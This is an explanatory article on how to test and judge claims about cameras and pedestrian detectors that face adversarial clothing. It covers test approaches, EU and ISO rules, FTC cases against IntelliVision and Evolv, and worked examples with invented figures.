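A test with ten members of staff can reveal a problem with the hospital's cameras, but it can't establish that the hospital has tested enough to trust them. People who evaluate security products disagree about how much testing is enough. Some want every product tested against the same set of known attacks, some keep attacking until something works, and some consider only the effects on the site and the people in it. The same product can therefore pass under one approach and fail under another.

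### Three approaches to testing

A *fixed test set* contains the same attacks for every product, presented in the same way. FIDO, iBeta and NIST all work roughly like this. According to an annex to ISO/IEC's presentation attack standard, testing a countermeasure on known attacks provides the rationale for a substantial security claim. If each laboratory improvised its own tests, the results would depend on its skill, and buyers couldn't compare products. A fixed set also lets suppliers reproduce a failure, fix it and show that the fix works.

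The weakness is that developers learn to pass the test. In the nine-defence study, for example, adversarial training worked well against an outfit computed without considering defences but failed against one computed to defeat it. The organisers can change the attacks or keep some secret, as NIST does, but then buyers don't know what the test covered.

Under the *one-success rule*, which Common Criteria evaluators use, a product fails if a single attack works repeatably within the rated effort. The argument for this rule is that attackers choose which attack to use and can copy any that others have found to work. But the verdict depends on the tester's skill and the effort rating, and it doesn't show how often an attack is likely to happen.

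The *whole-system* approach counts only the final effect, such as an intruder in the building. ISO/IEC leans toward this approach in a note on systems that check people against block and allow lists. If the system returns any identity, and this triggers an investigation that uncovers the attack, the designer would typically call that a success. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) similarly notes that most attacks in research target a model on its own, while a real adversary has to get past the whole system around it.

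A lock or a second check, such as a guard, may also remove a risk more cheaply than a better model, but this only works if someone tests those safeguards too.

### Do real attackers compute patterns?

The case for the whole-system approach rests partly on how real attackers behave. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argue that attackers use simple tactics against systems that rely on machine learning, and that security staff have therefore not prioritised defences against computed attacks. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies this argument to software that detects network intrusions. Outsiders can't see that software's gradients or query it, and the paper cites Apruzzese for the lack of concrete evidence that anyone has used gradients to evade it.

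In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) conclude that many adversarial threats don't justify the cost of a robust model, because an attack is unlikely or a measure outside machine learning works better. In a 2023 version of the paper, they examined supposedly real-world attacks, mostly from a public catalogue kept by the research organisation MITRE. Some came from academics who attacked real products without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to attack them.

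This is a good argument for first testing simple attacks that need no computation, such as wearing a photograph on a T-shirt or taking off a jacket between two cameras. It is a weaker argument for leaving out computed patterns, for three reasons.

Cameras are easier to practise on than network defences, because anyone can buy many of the models in use and test shirts at home. The wearer also doesn't have to compute a pattern if somebody else has published one. The lack of known cases is weaker evidence of safety for cameras than for spam or phishing defences, because a successful spam or phishing attack often leaves a message that someone can examine, while a watchlist camera's misses leave no such trace.

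Raff and colleagues don't reject robust models altogether. They also identify cases where an organisation should be concerned enough to need one.

### Choosing an approach for an application

A fixed test set is most useful for choosing between similar products, such as when a company is buying 5,000 door readers. It is also a reasonable minimum test where attackers are likely to use whatever is easiest to get. It becomes less informative once suppliers have had years to prepare for it.

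The one-success rule suits places where nobody is watching, attackers can practise, and one success does serious damage. It also suits cases where thousands of sites run the same software, because an attack found at one will probably work at the others.

The whole-system approach is more accurate if a trained person sees every attempt or a second control backs up the camera. It is also the best approach when people cause failures by accident. A pedestrian wearing reflective strips isn't trying to evade detection, so how often people wear such clothing matters as much as the miss rate.

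Most buyers need a mixture. They can use a fixed set to narrow down the products, attack the best one as hard as their budget allows, and then test it on site with the people who will operate it.

### What EU law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires AI systems classed as high-risk to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The measures must include, where appropriate, ways to deal with "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which include adversarial patterns.

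Article 15 sets no maximum success rate for attacks. It requires technical solutions "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", which allows any of the three approaches. Suppliers must also declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* summary. An accuracy figure measured under ordinary conditions might satisfy that duty, so a buyer still has to ask for results under attack.

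The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July, postponed the high-risk duties, which were due to apply on 2 August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, which include remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. A supplier who says today that a watchlist camera "meets Article 15" is claiming to meet a duty that doesn't yet apply.

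Annex III, as adopted in 2024, leaves out face recognition systems whose only purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be. A gate that compares an employee with the record on their badge would normally be exempt.

The supporting standards, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are responsible for, are also behind schedule. The Commission gave this as a reason for the postponement when it proposed the Omnibus. Once the EU publishes a reference to such a standard in its Official Journal, suppliers who follow the standard are presumed to meet the matching requirement. A draft doesn't have this effect, so a buyer should ask for the standard's number and its Official Journal reference.

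In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte and colleagues identify shortcomings in the Act's robustness and cybersecurity provisions and hope the standards and future benchmarks will address them. The most obvious gap for a tester is the word "appropriate", because two competent laboratories could interpret it differently and reach opposite verdicts on the same trial.

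### Guidance for road vehicles

Article 15 doesn't apply directly to most car systems because the 2024 text lists vehicle approval laws in a separate part of Annex I. Instead, lawmakers have to take the high-risk requirements into account when they write detailed rules under those laws.

For carmakers, ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers dangers that arise when nothing is broken, for example when a detector works as designed but doesn't recognise a person in unusual clothing. It sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers must reduce the risk from known hazards and look for unknown ones. The failures with reflective strips that IIHS reported in 2025 are now known hazards, so a carmaker can hardly defend leaving the strips out of its tests.

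ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats, which ISO/SAE 21434 covers, so which standard applies to adversarial clothing can depend on why someone wears it. If a car fails to detect a pedestrian who bought a shirt because she liked the print, the failure fits ISO 21448, but it looks more like a security problem if she wore the shirt to deceive the car. The danger to her is the same in both cases, and a buyer of the vision system should check that the supplier's safety and security teams haven't each left the case to the other.

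ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can issue before there is a full standard. The specification covers safety requirements for the AI component, the data used to develop and test it, and a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. It doesn't set a maximum miss rate for pedestrians or list clothes to test, so citing it is no substitute for trial results.

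### Two cases about unsupported claims

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that make claims without adequate evidence. In late 2024, it brought cases against IntelliVision, which sells face recognition software, and Evolv, which makes walk-through weapons scanners. Evolv's scanners use low-frequency electromagnetic fields, not cameras, but the case concerns a very similar claim about carried objects.

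The FTC's *Complaint* against IntelliVision mentions software built into home security panels that people unlock with their faces. Some details of the Evolv case come from the *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024).

| Company | Claim | What the FTC alleged |
|---|---|---|
| IntelliVision | The system "cannot be fooled by a photo or video image" | Its anti-spoofing tests were not sufficient for an unqualified claim and didn't compare demographic groups |
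| IntelliVision | One of the highest accuracy rates on the market | It had no tests to support this, and its algorithms were outside NIST's top 100 for false non-matches in December 2023 |
| IntelliVision | Trained on millions of faces | It used about 100,000 people and generated variants of their pictures |
| IntelliVision | "Zero gender or racial bias" | It had no tests to support this, and its error rates in NIST's tests differed by sex and region of birth |
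| Evolv | Detects all weapons | Scanners missed weapons in several schools, including a seven-inch knife later used to stab a student |
| Evolv | Ignores harmless items and reduces false alarms | Scanners flagged laptops, binders and water bottles, and false alarms reached 50% at a higher sensitivity |
| Evolv | A "fully independent third party" had tested the product | Evolv helped design the test and worked with the testers to remove negative findings from the report |

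Both companies settled without admitting the allegations. Evolv (2024) disagreed with them and stressed that the FTC had not challenged the "fundamental effectiveness" of its technology. The two positions are compatible, because a scanner can find many weapons and still not justify the promise that it finds them all.

The knife case also shows why a safety claim needs to specify the detection threshold. FTC officials reported that the school raised the sensitivity after the stabbing. Half the alarms may then have been false, or half the pupils may have set off false alarms, depending on how the school counted. If it was half the pupils, a school of 1,000 would have had to stop about 500 of them every morning. Detection largely depends on the sensitivity the user sets, according to the FTC filing quoted by NBC Chicago, so a supplier can't combine the detection rate from one setting with the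 false alarm rate from another.

The FTC's settlements with IntelliVision and Evolv describe what counts as adequate evidence. The *Decision and Order* bars IntelliVision from making claims about detecting spoofing unless it has competent and reliable testing. Qualified people must conduct the tests objectively, using methods that experts accept. IntelliVision must record the methods, the results, the number of images and of different people in them, and anything that contradicts the results. The order against Evolv, in the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), requires evidence that is sufficient "in quality and quantity" when judged against all the relevant and reliable evidence, so Evolv can't rely on a favourable trial and ignore unfavourable ones.

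Evolv also had to let some schools cancel their contracts. The order excluded schools that had tried the scanners for at least 30 days before buying, perhaps because they could already judge the product. The orders bind only these two companies, but buyers elsewhere can copy the orders' requirements into a contract.

### Matching a claim to its evidence

The following table draws on the reporting rules of ISO/IEC 30107-3 and the weaknesses of the published trials. No standard or regulator prescribes it. The claims become broader from top to bottom.

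| Claim | Evidence needed | What would still be unknown |
|---|---|---|
| "Detects these printed-face shirts at this gate" | Repeated attacks with those shirts on the installed gate, by several wearers, with error rates for genuine users at the same setting | Other portraits, fabrics and ways of wearing them |
| "Detects printed-face shirts at this gate" | Many portraits and wearers, several printing methods, and attempts to hold the print where a face should be | Masks, screens and computed patterns |
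| "Recognises listed people in patterned clothes" | Enrolled wearers walking past the camera, plain and random-print controls, and undetected faces counted as misses | Patterns computed on the product itself |
| "Resists attackers who know about the defence" | Patterns optimised against the defence, with checks for hidden gradients | Better optimisation methods |
| "Resists every attack of moderate potential" | A vulnerability assessment with a dated effort rating and no repeatable success | Attacks the evaluators didn't think of, or that have since become easier |
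| "Keeps intruders in patterned clothes out of this site" | Complete intrusions with the normal staff, alarms and locks, without warning the staff on duty | Other sites, other shifts and later staff |
| "Works whatever people wear" | No finite trial is enough | Every garment not tested |

One garment that repeatedly hides its wearer is enough to disprove the claim that no clothing can defeat the system, but the claim can't be proved by counting failed attacks. A confidence bound on the miss rate applies only to the kinds of clothes in the trial. If a system detects everyone in 10,000 crossings with 50 patterns, the bound for those patterns may be very low, but someone could still compute a new pattern that works. A mathematical certificate can cover every possible print, but existing ones cover only small patches.

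A supplier can usually fix a claim that is too broad by narrowing it. For example, it could replace "works whatever people wear" with "in tests with 30 people and 12 computed patterns, the alarm missed 2% of crossings", which is less impressive but can be checked by a buyer.

### Example: an unattended access gate

A hypothetical research institute has an entrance that nobody watches at night. Staff present a badge, and the gate compares their face with the badge holder's record. The supplier claims that the gate resists attacks using T-shirts printed with faces. All the figures in this example are invented.

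In the supplier's test, 30 people make ten attempts each, wearing 30 different portraits. The gate accepts six of the 300 attacks, an IAPAR of 2%. That rate would easily meet FIDO's 7% limit for a single species.

However, all six successes come from one man, who held the shirt up in front of his own face. The institute asks ten other people to copy him, and they get in on 40 of 50 attempts (80%). The method requires a stolen badge, a photograph of its owner and an afternoon's work. This is well within any reasonable effort limit for this entrance, so the gate fails the one-success rule.

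Suppose the institute expects one thief a year to try this once. A 2% success rate would mean about one intrusion in 50 years, while an 80% rate would mean about four every five years. The 2% figure is no use for planning, because it is an average over 29 people who used a poor method and one who found a good one. Locking the badge after three failed attempts would hardly help, since at least one of three independent attempts at 80% succeeds 99% of the time.

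The institute could have a remote guard check a video of every night entry. In a blind test, guards notice 27 of 30 people holding up a shirt. At that rate, the check would lower the attack's success rate from 80% to about 8%, or about one intrusion every 12 years. But with only 30 trials, the guards' true miss rate could be as high as 24%, which would mean a success rate of 19% and an intrusion about every five years.

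A keypad would probably be cheaper and more effective, because someone who has stolen a badge and found a photograph still doesn't have the code. Raff and colleagues recommend first considering measures outside machine learning, such as this one. But staff may share codes or write them on the badge, so the institute should check for this too.

The institute should reject the supplier's claim about the gate, but it can still use the entrance with a keypad. If the building contains something dangerous, it should add the guard and ask the supplier to fix the weakness. The retest should include the gate's response after it refuses someone. ISO/IEC requires test reports on verification systems to describe any feedback after a failed attempt, and a message such as "move your face higher" would help a thief using a shirt to fool the gate more than it would help most employees.

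### Example: a pedestrian detector

A bus company is considering automatic emergency braking. The supplier claims that the system detects pedestrians at night "regardless of clothing". The table shows invented figures for a million occasions when the detector has to find a pedestrian in the dark.

| Clothing | Occasions | Miss rate | Pedestrians missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clothes | 979,990 | 1% | 9,800 |
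| Reflective strips | 20,000 | 30% | 6,000 |
| Computed pattern | 10 | 90% | 9 |

The computed pattern has by far the highest miss rate but causes only nine of about 15,800 misses, because few pedestrians have a reason to wear it. Reflective strips cause 6,000, so the company should spend its testing budget on workwear and ordinary clothes before it considers computed prints. If a fashion brand made the pattern popular enough for one pedestrian in 1,000 to wear it, the pattern would cause about 900 misses, and the company might have to change these priorities.

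The supplier offers six runs in which the bus stopped for a dummy in black clothes. Even if the runs were independent, six successes would be consistent with a miss rate of up to 39%, and the runs provide no evidence about strips. To show that the miss rate for strips is below 2%, the company would need 149 independent runs without a miss. The tests should vary the dummy's size, clothes, direction and speed, because repeating the same run 149 times would not be enough.

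The right decision also depends on where the buses drive. On ordinary roads, the detector misses about 1.6% of pedestrians overall. In the company's depot, where every employee wears strips at night, it would miss 30%. The company might reasonably accept the system on the road as a backup for an attentive driver, but it shouldn't use automatic braking as a reason to relax any safety rule in the depot.

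### When to test again

A test result applies only to the version and settings tested, so the contract should list the changes that require a retest and oblige the supplier to announce them.

| Change | What the old evidence can still do | Minimum new test |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Stored scores can show the new error rates | Complete crossings, if the change also affects the tracker or alarm |
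| Model or defence | Old recordings can reveal new failures | Old recordings, then patterns computed for the new version |
| Camera, lens or compression | It can help choose which garments to test first | A physical trial with the most effective garments and controls |
| Newly published attack | It still applies to the attacks it covered | The new attack, and improved versions if it nearly works |
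| New site, uniform or staffing | Results for the software alone may still apply | Complete encounters under the new conditions |

ISO/IEC notes that operators can run newer PAD methods on samples they captured earlier, which is a good reason to keep the original video from a trial. Replaying the video takes little enough effort to do after every update. If the new model misses people whom the old one found, the supplier has a problem to fix. But a replay with no new misses doesn't show that the new model is safe, because nobody designed the recorded patterns to fool it.

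Effort ratings also go out of date when somebody publishes an attack, so someone should check the literature at least once a year and after any widely reported attack.

The 2024 text of the AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification to a high-risk system. A small change in threshold may not count as substantial, even though it can determine whether a disguise works, so the buyer shouldn't rely on the Act alone.

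### Publishing results without helping attackers

Testers who publish a failure help buyers avoid a weak product and press its supplier to fix it, but they may also show attackers what to try. If most attackers use simple tactics and rarely compute their own patterns, as some argue, a printable pattern is much more useful to them than a paper that explains how to compute one.

Secrecy can also leave owners uninformed. When researchers fooled access-control devices and a car without naming them, owners could not tell whether their own were affected. Suppliers may call a result sensitive when it is merely embarrassing. The allegations about Evolv's edited report show why buyers need the unfavourable results too.

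The best compromise is to publish the results and the product version but give the design file only to the supplier, with a deadline for a fix. Testers have to judge how long to allow, since a software update may take weeks and a new camera may take a year. If the supplier misses the deadline, the testers should tell the operators, who can post a guard or add a lock while they wait for the fix.
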